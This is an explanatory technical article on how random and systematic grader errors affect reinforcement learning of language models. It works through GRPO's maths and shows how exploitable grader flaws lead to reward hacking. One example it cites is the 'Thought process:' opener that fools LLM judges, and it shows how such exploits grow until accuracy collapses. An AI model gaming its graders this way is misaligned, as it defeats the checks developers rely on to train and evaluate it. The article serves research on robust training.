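# Random grader errors and exploitable grader flaws when reinforcement learning environments are scaled up

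## How graders steer training, and two ways they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks whose results a machine can check, such as sums with a known answer or programs that must pass tests. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, the term comes from Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and DeepSeek's model R1 made the approach popular.

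A reinforcement learning environment is a task together with the setting in which the model acts and the grader that scores the result. The grader, which many papers call the verifier, may be a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, a suite of tests that runs the model's code, or another language model that serves as judge. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a state-of-the-art model may be too expensive to use as a judge, which makes smaller models and simple rule-based checkers attractive despite their faults. A developer who wants thousands of environments can also hardly inspect every answer key by hand. Grader mistakes therefore come with scale, and the question is which of them average out as the number of environments grows and which of them the model increasingly exploits as training continues.

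### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution over responses, so for any given task, some answers are likely and others are rare. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a task. Training changes the distribution in many small steps. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's paper DeepSeekMath, each step is based on comparing several rollouts of the same task.

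Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a step into four stages. The policy writes a group of G responses to one task, eight for instance. The grader gives each response a reward r, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

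A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Last comes the update. Write θ for the policy's parameters, x for the task, y_i for the i-th response and π_θ(y_i | x) for the probability that the policy gives to that response. The parameters then move by

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ A_i ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i | x)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters so that response y_i becomes more likely. A positive advantage moves the policy in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way.

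Under this formula, a response gains probability only by scoring better than the others in its group, not by meeting an absolute standard. If all eight responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the step doesn't change the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the grader is correct. A grading error therefore matters only if it changes how the responses in a group compare with each other.

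### False positives, false negatives and the oracle reward

A false positive is a wrong response that earns a reward. A false negative is a correct response that the grader refuses. Their effect on a step is easy to work out by hand. Take eight responses, two of them correct:

| Grader's verdicts | Advantage of the correct responses | Advantage of the wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| No error | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
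| One false positive | +1.29 each | +1.29 for the one that passed, −0.77 for the other five |
| One false negative | +2.65 for the one that passed, −0.38 for the one refused | −0.38 each |

The false positive causes the update to strengthen a wrong answer exactly as much as the right ones, which gain less than they should. The false negative causes it to make a correct answer less likely, along with the wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare passes the most weight. If all eight responses to a hard task are wrong, a single false positive gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

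The oracle reward is the reward that a perfect grader would have given. Egashira and colleagues could track it throughout training because their task was adding and subtracting decimals, and a program can always compute the right answer. In other settings, the oracle reward usually can't be observed. The algorithm raises the reward from the actual grader, and the oracle reward rises with it only as far as the two agree. Where they disagree, Egashira and colleagues distinguish delay (the oracle reward reaches the level of error-free training, but late), plateau (it stalls below that level) and collapse (it falls). What counts as a perfect grader also depends on what the developer wants, as Gupta and Joshi observe. If the developer wants valid reasoning as well as a right final answer, then a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive.

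Analyses usually summarize a grader by the share of wrong responses it rewards and the share of correct responses it rejects. Many combine these two rates into Youden's index, J, which is 1 minus their sum. A perfect grader has J = 1, and a grader whose verdicts carry no information has J = 0.

### Random and systematic errors

Two graders with identical error rates can affect a policy very differently. Egashira and colleagues call an error random when, given whether the response is correct, it does not depend on the task or on what the response contains. The standard model is a biased coin. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe the grader as a noisy channel that flips the verdict with one probability for correct responses and another for wrong ones. The coin must also be tossed again each time, though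 this condition often goes unstated. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make it explicit in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. In their coding experiments, they redraw the errors whenever a task is repeated, and they warn that such noise does not model a grader's persistent blind spots. Under random error, nothing the policy writes can change either error rate, so both stay constant throughout training.

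A systematic error depends on some property of the task or the response, so it recurs whenever that property does. The trigger is the feature of a response that sets off the error, such as a particular word or a number close enough to the right one. The rates of systematic errors can change during training, because the policy may come to produce the trigger more or less often.

The nearest thing to a random error in ordinary use is a judge whose verdict on the same input varies from run to run. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge ten times over the same comparisons, using the setting that is supposed to remove chance from its output. About 5% of verdicts flipped between runs, but the flips largely averaged out, so no candidate model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed. Ayyagari was studying leaderboards, where no model is trained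 on the verdicts. Even these errors fit the definition of random only loosely. The flip rate was about 40% on the items whose verdict ever changed, so the instability was concentrated in a minority of comparisons, whereas a strictly random error would be equally likely on all correct responses and equally likely on all wrong ones.

Judges also make mistakes that re-running them does not fix. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, found that each judge's scores were consistent but biased in its own direction. Averaging many runs of such a judge, in the audit's words, "sharpens a biased estimate". The same judge can make both kinds of error, and testing whether it agrees with itself detects only the random part.

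### Flaws in one environment and flaws in many

Some systematic errors affect only one environment, and the simplest example is a wrong answer key. If the answer to a problem is 42 but the key says 24, every correct response fails and any response that ends in 24 passes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguish errors in the reference answer from errors in the checking program, and they consider wrong references harder to fix because engineers can often repair a checker permanently. They also object to experiments that flip rewards at random, because practical checkers are mostly deterministic rules that return the same verdict on the same response every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes the same point about code. A gap in a task's test suite lets the same wrong program through every time, but it affects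 only that task.

An answer key can also be correct but incomplete. Zhu and Kang found problems with several valid answers where the key listed only one, so the grader marked the others wrong.

A shared flaw is a systematic error that the same behaviour triggers in many environments. A typical example is a checker that rejects an unusual format. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct mathematical answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four checkers, two of which were settings of the same software library. The share of rewritten answers that passed ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. It would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. A policy that tends to end its answers with a full stop would lose reward on every task that uses this checker.

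Xin's audit also found a flaw that recurs across environments but appears only on some tasks. One checker allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the answer key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. This threshold isn't visible in the overall rate, which shows only that the checker passed 16.0% of off-by-one answers.

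### Flaws that the policy can trigger

Whether training strengthens a grader's flaw depends on whether the policy can trigger it. The standard example is a judge that passes a response because of its opening phrase. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on responses that consisted only of "Thought process:". Two large open models, LLaMA3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accepted this as a correct solution 60 to 90% of the time across five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to general knowledge. These tests don't show how the same judges would treat a long wrong solution that merely begins with the phrase. Still, the phrase takes no skill to write and works on nearly any question, so a policy could easily use it.

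Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on both the policy and the grader. Egashira and colleagues built a grader that rewarded any response containing the word "python" and trained a small instruction-following model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, against it. The model never wrote the word during training, so it never found the flaw, although other models in the study did. Another of their graders had a flaw triggered by responses within a certain length range. Models found this range hard to hit deliberately, and in most settings the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3. The update rule explains these results because it can raise the probability only of responses the policy has sampled.

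Wrong answer keys divide the same way. Zhu and Kang made some faulty keys by drawing a random integer between 1 and 1,000, which a policy will rarely match. They made others from wrong answers the model had given earlier, which a policy will match often because it was already inclined to give them. Both kinds of flaw affect a single task. When the key is a random integer, every answer in most groups scores zero and the step changes nothing, but when the key is the model's own mistake, the step reinforces that mistake.

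With false negatives, by contrast, a policy gains by avoiding whatever triggers them. If a full stop makes the grader reject a correct answer, responses without the full stop have a higher advantage, and the policy learns to leave it out. The policy cannot avoid false negatives this way when the answer key is wrong and the grader rejects every correct answer.

### Two meanings of "random"

People use the word "random" for errors that affect training quite differently. Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 environments and finds 500 wrong answer keys with no pattern to them, and a colleague has a judge that gives the wrong verdict one time in twenty for no discernible reason. Both would call the errors random, and both might report an error rate of 5%.

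If a policy makes eight attempts at each task on each of three passes through the collection, it makes 24 attempts per task. The unsteady judge gets about one of those 24 verdicts wrong on every task, but its errors are redrawn on each pass and fall on different attempts, and the other 23 verdicts outweigh the wrong one. With the faulty keys, chance determines only which tasks are affected. The grader makes no errors on 9,500 tasks and rejects every correct answer to the remaining 500 on all three passes, so further attempts at those 500 only repeat the same wrong feedback.

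Scatter itself offers some protection. If nothing connects the 500 wrong keys, the behaviours they reward have little in common and don't reinforce one another. But an inspector can easily overlook a connection. If the same model wrote all the keys and made the same conceptual mistake each time, the faulty tasks would share a flaw that rewarded one behaviour, even though they looked scattered by subject and date.

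### Why the number of environments matters

Scaling from 1,000 environments to 10,000 affects these errors differently. Errors that are redrawn each time the grader runs push the policy in no consistent direction, while correct verdicts do, so more data can compensate for them, though learning is slower. An isolated wrong answer key also matters less, because it now affects one task in 10,000. But if developers keep adding wrong keys at the same rate, the share of tasks that teach nothing or teach something false does not fall.

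Adding environments does not dilute a flaw that their graders share. If one judge grades all 10,000 environments, a phrase that fools it earns reward in all of them, and the tenfold larger collection gives the model ten times as many places to discover and practice the phrase. Egashira and colleagues conclude that longer training cannot reliably overcome systematic errors. Using a variety of graders might help, since a phrase that fools one judge may fail with another. Cheap production tends to reduce that variety when it generates tasks from one template and sends all the answers to the same checker.

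## Why random errors average out

A grader that makes random errors usually still passes correct responses more often than wrong ones, and training responds to that difference. Higher error rates shrink the difference and slow learning, but the policy keeps moving in the right direction as long as correct responses pass more often.

### From two error rates to one number

Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. A wrong response earns a reward of 1 with probability a, so its expected reward is a. A correct response earns 1 unless the grader wrongly refuses it, so its expected reward is 1 − b. If r is the reward from the actual grader and r* is the oracle reward, which is 0 or 1, a single line covers both cases:

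E[r | r*] = a + (1 − a − b) r*

Cai and colleagues state as a proposition that, in their noisy channel, the faulty grader gives on average the oracle reward multiplied by 1 − a − b, plus a constant a. The multiplier is Youden's index, J.

Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so J = 0.7. On average, the grader passes 10 of every 100 wrong responses and 80 of every 100 correct ones. A perfect grader would pass none of the wrong responses and all of the correct ones.

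The constant disappears when the algorithm compares responses within a group. Let w be the share of the policy's responses to a task that are wrong. The average reward is then q = (1 − b) − Jw, and subtracting it from the two expected rewards leaves

correct response: (1 − b) − q = Jw

wrong response: a − q = −J(1 − w)

Without errors, the same subtraction gives w and −(1 − w). Random errors therefore shrink both values by the factor J but don't change their signs. The false-positive rate no longer appears separately because it raises every response's expected reward equally and cancels in the subtraction. When half the responses are wrong, the example gives +0.35 and −0.35 instead of +0.5 and −0.5.

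Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling is exact only when the group average is simply subtracted from each reward. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which in a large group is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of correct responses then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. In the example, σ is about 0.497, compared with 0.5 for a perfect grader, so the gap falls from 2 to 1.41, again a factor of about 0.7.

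The argument predates the training of language models on checkable tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) described a noisy reward by a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true reward shows up as each observed one. For rewards of 0 and 1, the determinant of this matrix is (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab, which is J. They proved that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to the best policy if it learns from a corrected reward computed with the matrix. The correction adds variance and so slows convergence, and their bound on the number of samples needed depends on the determinant. The argument for GRPO needs no correction, because the group comparison removes the constant and J only rescales what is left.

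### What the weaker signal costs

Rollouts differ mostly in ways unrelated to correctness, such as wording, length and the order of steps, and these differences add noise to each rollout's gradient. Averaging over n rollouts shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n. The part of the gradient that separates right answers from wrong ones does not shrink with n, but random errors multiply it by roughly J. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio therefore takes 1/J² times as many rollouts. That is about twice as many for J = 0.7, four times as many for J = 0.5 and a hundred times as many for J = 0.1.

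That estimate holds when about half the responses are correct. Away from that point, the standard deviation changes the result considerably. The table shows J/σ for the same grader (a = 0.1, b = 0.2) on tasks of different difficulty.

| Share of responses correct | Advantage gap, perfect grader | Advantage gap, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 | Rollouts needed for the same signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
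| 1% | 10.05 | 2.26 | 19.7 times as many |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 3.2 times |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 4.5 times |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.73 | 33.8 times |

On the hardest task, 1,000 responses contain 10 correct ones, of which 8 pass, and 990 wrong ones, of which 99 pass. False passes therefore outnumber true ones by about twelve to one. On the easiest task, the grader rejects 198 correct responses and 9 wrong ones, so a rejection is weak evidence that a response is wrong. False positives do the most harm on tasks that the policy can hardly solve yet, and false negatives on tasks that it has nearly mastered. An error rate that looks modest for the whole collection can still be harmful on the hardest and easiest tasks.

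The strongest argument for cheap environments is that adding more of them can make up for the signal lost to random grader errors. All tasks update the same parameters, so their gradients add up. If N tasks exercise related skills, the part of the gradient that favours correct answers grows with N, while independent random errors partly cancel and grow only with √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to J√N. Going from 1,000 environments to 10,000 multiplies √N by 3.16, so 10,000 environments whose graders have J = 0.32 would give about the same ratio as 1,000 with perfect graders, provided that the new tasks teach as much as the old ones and that the errors are random.

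### Rate, not fate

Rad and colleagues ask whether random errors change where training ends or only how fast it gets there. They treat each task as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering, which they call reasoning modes. Some modes are correct and others are wrong, and training moves probability between them. In the simplest version, with one mode of each kind, the share of wrong responses changes over training time t according to

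dw/dt = −η · (J/σ(w)) · w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and J/σ(w) is the advantage gap. The factor w(1 − w) enters twice, for different reasons. An update can only compare right with wrong when the policy produces both, so the push is weak if nearly all responses are of one kind. The same push also moves a probability less when that probability is already close to 0 or 1. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction:

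- **J > 0.** The share of wrong responses falls towards 0 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.
- **J = 0.** The expected change is zero everywhere. A grader that passes 30% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones is of this kind, and accuracy under it only wanders with the luck of sampling.
- **J < 0.** The share of wrong responses rises towards 1. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, for instance, wrong responses pass more often than correct ones. Such a grader still carries information, since swapping its passes and fails would make J positive.

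"Rate, not fate" is the authors' phrase for the case J > 0: noisy and clean training have the same endpoint, and errors affect only the speed. They estimate that J = 0.5 requires about twice as many steps. (Their printed formula for the ratio of the two speeds has 1/J where their equation gives J, but the estimate itself is consistent with the equation.)

This 1/J estimate is consistent with the 1/J² above. The policy reaches the same expected accuracy as in clean training after 1/J times as many steps, but keeping its random variation as low as in clean training takes 1/J² times as many rollouts in total.

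The slowdown is also uneven over the course of training. If the grader never rejects a correct response, the remaining share of wrong responses eventually falls as 1/t², so doubling the training time cuts it to a quarter. With any false negatives, the share falls only as 1/t, so doubling the time halves it. Near the end, almost every rejected response is correct, and these rejections keep the standard deviation from shrinking as it would under a perfect grader.

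In Rad and colleagues' experiment at J = 0.3, a grader with only false negatives trained a slightly better model than one with only false positives. They connect this result to the late-stage rates, but those rates favor the grader with false positives, and training stopped long before they could matter. Their equation gives a simpler explanation. The model began with about 13% of its answers correct, and at that level J/σ is about 1.6 for the grader with false negatives and 0.7 for the grader with false positives.

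With several modes on each side, the equation gains a positive factor that depends on how widely the responses are spread, but the sign of J still determines the direction of change. The wrong modes lose probability as a group, and what remains spreads evenly among them because each has the same chance of a false pass. Among the correct modes, the one that was most common at the start ends up with nearly all the probability, as it would with a perfect grader.

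### Errors that strike a whole group at once

The derivation so far assumes that errors are independent across responses, but random errors can also affect all the responses in a group together. Plesner and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the grader reverses every verdict in a group with probability p and otherwise reverses none.

Reversal turns each reward r_i into 1 − r_i. The group's average becomes 1 minus the old average, and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage A_i becomes −A_i. The expected advantage is

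(1 − p) · A_i + p · (−A_i) = (1 − 2p) · A_i

This agrees with the general rule, because a = b = p gives J = 1 − 2p. In the group of eight with two correct responses, the clean advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. If p = 0.2, the policy receives these advantages four times in five and their negatives one time in five, which average to +1.04 and −0.35. The expected update keeps the correct direction as long as p is below one half, even though each reversed group pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

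Plesner and colleagues also analyze a version with two independent random decisions for each group. With probability b the grader rejects everything that should pass, and with probability a it passes everything that should fail. If neither happens, the rewards are correct, and if both happen, they are reversed. If exactly one happens, all the rewards are equal and the step changes nothing. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the rewards are correct in 72% of groups, reversed in 2% and equal in 26%. The expected advantage is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 times the clean one, which is J again. Exchanging a and b would leave all three probabilities unchanged, so an experiment of this design cannot show whether false positives or false negatives are worse.

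Averaging doesn't require errors within a group to be independent of each other, but it does require them to be redrawn on each pass. If a grader reverses the same 20% of tasks on every pass, J is −1 on those tasks and 1 on the rest, and later passes don't correct what the model learned from the reversed grades.

### Normalisation, clipping and the KL penalty

The clean factor J describes an average reward, and practical training algorithms do several things to rewards that averages do not pass through unchanged.

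GRPO normalises rewards using each group's own mean and standard deviation, which include any grader errors. Plesner and colleagues stress that two kinds of noise can give the same expected reward but different expected advantages, because dividing by a standard deviation is not a linear operation. When all eight responses in a group are wrong, a perfect grader gives them all the same score, as does a grader that reverses its verdict on the whole group, so the step changes nothing. But if each response has an independent 10% chance of a false pass, at least one passes in 57% of such groups, and the step then strengthens a wrong answer. Each wrong response is equally likely to pass, so these updates favour no particular kind of wrong answer, but they do add noise that whole-group errors with the same error rates would not.

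Random errors may also leave part of the reward unchanged. In Plesner and colleagues' coding experiments, a response without a properly marked block of code received −0.25, and the injected errors never changed this penalty. Such a response scores below every response with a marked block, whether or not the test results are reversed. The policy can therefore learn to format its answers even at p = 0.5, where the test results carry no information. A rising reward under heavy noise may reflect better formatting rather than better programs.

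Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. The algorithm tracks the ratio between the probability the updated policy gives to each piece of a response and the probability it had when the response was sampled. Once this ratio leaves a fixed interval (0.80 to 1.28 in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues), the objective offers no reward for going further in the favoured direction. It still penalises a ratio that has gone too far in the wrong direction. Because of this asymmetry, reversing an advantage no longer exactly reverses its effect. Plesner and colleagues calculate that whole-group reversal turns the expected objective into

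(1 − 2p) · (clean objective) − p · |A| · D

where D is the distance by which the ratio lies outside the interval. The extra term pulls the policy back towards where it stood when it sampled the batch. Rad and colleagues find that clipping has no first-order effect, but their result assumes steps so small that the ratios stay inside the interval. The two analyses are consistent, and which one describes a given run depends on its step size and on how often it reuses each batch.

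Even when the gradient is correctly scaled, the step may not be, because most training runs use Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Plesner and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a 30% weaker gradient means 30% slower training.

A KL penalty weakens the argument most, because it changes the endpoint. Developers add this cost to keep the policy from drifting too far from the starting model. In Rad and colleagues' equation, it acts as a spring that pulls the share of wrong responses back towards its value in the starting model, w₀. The reward pulls the other way, and training comes to rest at the share w* where the two forces balance:

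log(w*/(1 − w*)) = log(w₀/(1 − w₀)) − k · (J/σ(w*)) · w*(1 − w*)

The constant k measures how strongly the reward acts on the policy relative to the penalty. If J > 0, the resting point lies between 0 and w₀, so the policy improves but never becomes perfect. If J = 0, the resting point is w₀ and the policy doesn't change. If J < 0, the policy ends up worse than it began, although the penalty prevents complete collapse.

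Suppose the starting model is right half the time and k = 4. With a perfect grader, the equation gives a final accuracy of 82%. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the final accuracy is 75%, and further training does not raise it because this is a stable equilibrium. Cutting the penalty weight by 30% would bring the accuracy back to about 80%. The value of k was chosen for convenience, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the loss in a real run.

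In a related result, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) finds that reward noise flattens its bound on how much a GRPO update can improve the policy, and suggests adapting the strength of regularisation to the noise. "Rate, not fate" therefore applies to training without a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi's survey likewise concludes that random errors lower final accuracy when there is a KL penalty or the training budget is fixed.

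### What the argument assumes

The policy must sometimes produce a correct answer for training to help. In Rad and colleagues' equation, a task on which every response is wrong (w = 1) stays at w = 1 whatever the value of J, even with perfect grading, because the update has no correct response to strengthen. If the policy almost never solves a task, random errors greatly increase the compute needed to learn it, as the 1% row in the table above indicates.

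Training must also last long enough, because noisy and clean runs reach the same endpoint only in the limit, and real runs stop before then. Rad and colleagues trained for only 1,410 steps and say that they cannot tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained models on code with weak test suites. J was above zero, so the theory predicts that false positives eventually die out, but their share stayed flat in two of three model families within the training horizon. Errors from weak tests are not strictly random, so this result does not refute the theory, but false positives may take more training to disappear than any developer would pay for.

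J has to be positive on every task, not just on average, because responses are compared only within a task. El Mansouri and colleagues allow error rates to vary between tasks but require J to be above zero on each one. The variation does no harm by itself, since the group comparison removes each task's constant a. If 90% of graders are perfect and 10% are reversed, the average J is 0.8, but training on the reversed tasks pushes the model towards wrong answers. Raw accuracy is an even poorer guide than average J. On a task where 5% of responses are correct, a grader that rejects everything is right 95% of the time but has J = 0.

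The most important assumption is that nothing in the response changes the grader's error rates, which is what defines a random error. Cai and colleagues also assume that, given whether the response is correct, randomness in the grader is independent of randomness in the policy's sampling. They acknowledge that real graders can violate the first assumption, for example when a stock phrase makes a judge more lenient. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that four of the main analyses, including those of Cai and colleagues and Rad and colleagues, treat grader errors as independent draws with fixed rates.

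Evidence from an actual checker suggests that grading errors are often not independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between the grading failures of eight rollouts of the same task, where 0 means failures are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. Differences in difficulty between tasks may explain part of that figure. Correlation alone would not stop errors from averaging out, as whole-group reversal shows. It becomes a problem when failures cluster because of something in the task or the response that will still be there on the next pass.

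The derivation assumes that all wrong responses pass at the same rate a. Suppose instead that the rate depends on content, and a particular kind of wrong response y passes at its own rate a(y). Subtracting the group average removes only the average pass rate of wrong responses, ā, so y's expected reward is still a(y) − ā higher than that of the average wrong response. More rollouts and training steps make the estimate of this difference more precise but do not shrink the difference itself.

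## Why repeatable flaws survive averaging and grow

The difference a(y) − ā describes a single task. Splitting an update over many environments into its parts shows what happens to that difference as the number of environments grows.

### One update in four parts

Take a single behaviour, such as opening every answer with a certain phrase, and ask how far one training step moves the policy towards it. Each of the N environments contributes a push, and the step follows their average:

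average push = s + c·f + (1/N) Σ u_i + (1/N) Σ e_i

The first term, s, is the push that perfect graders would give. A shared flaw adds a push f in a fraction c of the environments. The term u_i is the push from flaws confined to environment i, such as a wrong answer key, and e_i is the push from its grader's random errors and chance variation in sampling. Both u_i and e_i average zero over all the environments a developer might build, because any shared bias is counted in c·f.

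If the u_i are independent with standard deviation τ, their average is typically about τ/√N. The grader makes fresh random errors on each pass, so after T passes through the collection the average random error is about σ/√(NT), where σ is the standard deviation of the random error in one environment on one pass. Repeating the same tasks therefore reduces only the random error. Adding tasks also reduces the average of the u_i, but neither method reduces c·f.

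Suppose that u_i and e_i together have a standard deviation of 1 and that the shared push c·f is 0.1. With 100 environments, the standard error of the average is also 0.1, so noise reverses the shared push in about 16% of runs. With 10,000 environments, the standard error falls to 0.01, a tenth of the push, and a reversal practically never happens. The push is still 0.1, but there is less noise to hide it. A rarer flaw needs more environments to stand out from the noise. For example, a flaw that pushes with strength 1 in one environment out of a hundred has an average push of 0.01, which equals one standard error at 10,000 environments and ten at a million.

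Statisticians describe the same limit as an effective sample size. If the errors of any two environments have a correlation of ρ, averaging N environments reduces the error only as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.01, a correlation an inspector would hardly notice, 100 environments are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, 1,000 to about 91 and 10,000 to about 99, and adding more never brings the equivalent above 100.

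Averaging does not shrink the true signal s either, so its ratio to c·f is the same at any N. With more environments, training follows s + c·f more closely. Whether this helps depends on the size of f, which can change during training.

### How a rare exploit grows

A policy that has moved towards the phrase writes it more often, so the grader rewards it more often, and the next push is larger. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection and relate it to the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its reward above average:

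dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

p_i is the share of responses of type i, r_i is their average reward, and r̄ is the policy's average reward. In the paper's analysis, every wrong type has the same false-positive rate, and the result changes if one of them has a different rate.

A hypothetical policy starts with 20% correct responses, 78% ordinary wrong ones and 2% that contain an exploit, such as a phrase that fools a judge. One set of graders makes random errors and passes 5% of all wrong responses. A second set passes the exploit in half of the environments and makes no other mistakes.

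| Response type | Starting share | Advantage, 5% random false positives | Advantage, exploit passes in half the environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | +0.76 | +0.79 |
| Ordinary wrong | 78% | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| Exploiting | 2% | −0.19 | +0.29 |

These advantages leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which would not change their signs. Under random errors, the average reward is 0.24 and wrong responses of either type have an expected reward of 0.05, so both types become less common at the same rate. Under the shared flaw, the average reward is 0.21 and the exploit's expected reward is 0.5, so the exploit becomes more common. But at the start, the graders with the shared flaw pass only 1.25% of wrong responses, a quarter of the rate under random errors. Their J is 0.99 against 0.95, so anyone selecting graders by measured error rate would choose the ones with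 the shared flaw.

Correct answers still outgrow the exploit when the policy can find them. In the solution to the equation, each type's share is proportional to its starting share times e^(r_i t), where t is training time in arbitrary units. Correct responses pass one half at t = 1.4. The exploit rises to 2.5% of responses, then declines once the average reward exceeds the 0.5 it earns. The false-positive rate still climbs towards 50%, because exploits make up a growing share of the few remaining wrong responses. A rising false-positive rate is therefore not by itself a sign that training is failing.

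If the exploit passes in every environment, it earns as much as a correct answer, so the ratio of correct answers to exploits stays at ten to one and accuracy levels off at 91%. The same happens within the flawed half of the environments if the policy learns to recognise them.

On tasks that the policy cannot solve, the starting mix is 98% ordinary wrong responses and 2% exploits. The average reward is 0.01, the exploit's advantage is +0.49, and no other type of response has a positive advantage. Exploits exceed half of responses at t = 7.8 and 99% at t = 17. Correct answers on easier tasks spread faster, so a developer would see progress first and the exploit later. A neural network also does not learn each task separately, so a phrase that it picked up on the unsolvable tasks may appear in its responses to others. The equation does not include this effect.

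Unlike the simpler equation, Rad and colleagues' actual equation for GRPO multiplies each response type's advantage by the type's current share, which slows changes in rare types. Suppose that correct answers make up 0.1% of responses on a hard task and exploits make up 2%, with advantages of +0.99 and +0.49 respectively. After multiplying by the shares, the push toward exploits is about ten times as strong as the push toward correct answers. Under the simpler equation, correct answers would gain on exploits from the first step.

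In both versions, an exploit can grow only if the policy produces it, which becomes more likely at larger scale. If an exploit appears in one out of 100,000 responses on average, it has a 21% chance of appearing at least once across 1,000 environments with 24 rollouts each, and a 91% chance across 10,000 environments.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

When random false negatives are the only grader error, they just slow training. They do more damage alongside an exploit because they lower the average reward for correct responses. Suppose the exploit passes in every environment and the graders randomly reject 20% of correct responses. A correct response then earns 0.8 on average, while an exploiting one earns 1.

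| Training time t | Correct responses | Exploiting responses | Average reward from the graders | J at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 52% | 8% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 74% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 57% | 42% | 0.88 | −0.20 |
| 20 | 15% | 85% | 0.97 | −0.20 |

The graders' reward rises throughout, while accuracy more than triples and then collapses. Either error alone would have left the policy at 91% or better. J passes through zero exactly when accuracy peaks, so its sign gives the direction of movement at each moment, as in the J analysis of random errors. But J was 0.78 at the start, and a developer who measured it then would have had no reason to worry. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that drift and say that their equation then describes only the current direction. The equation has no rule for how the rates drift, which here depends on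 the policy.

The example assumes that a response is either correct or exploiting. A policy that can write the phrase and also solve the problem earns 1 for doing both, so training no longer pushes it away from correct answers. Egashira and colleagues capture this difference with conditional advantage, which measures whether responses containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than average by the oracle reward.

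### The same curve in learned reward models

Researchers measured a rise and fall of this kind before training on checkable tasks became common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. The same model grades every prompt, so its flaws are shared across prompts. To get an oracle reward for comparison, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models while recording the scores from both the smaller model and the oracle.

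The score from the large model, which they call the gold reward, first rose and then fell as optimisation went on. They found that a simple formula fits the curve for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, which measures how far training has changed the distribution of responses. α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss, and the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, while β fell smoothly as reward model size increased, so a larger reward model allowed more optimisation before the decline.

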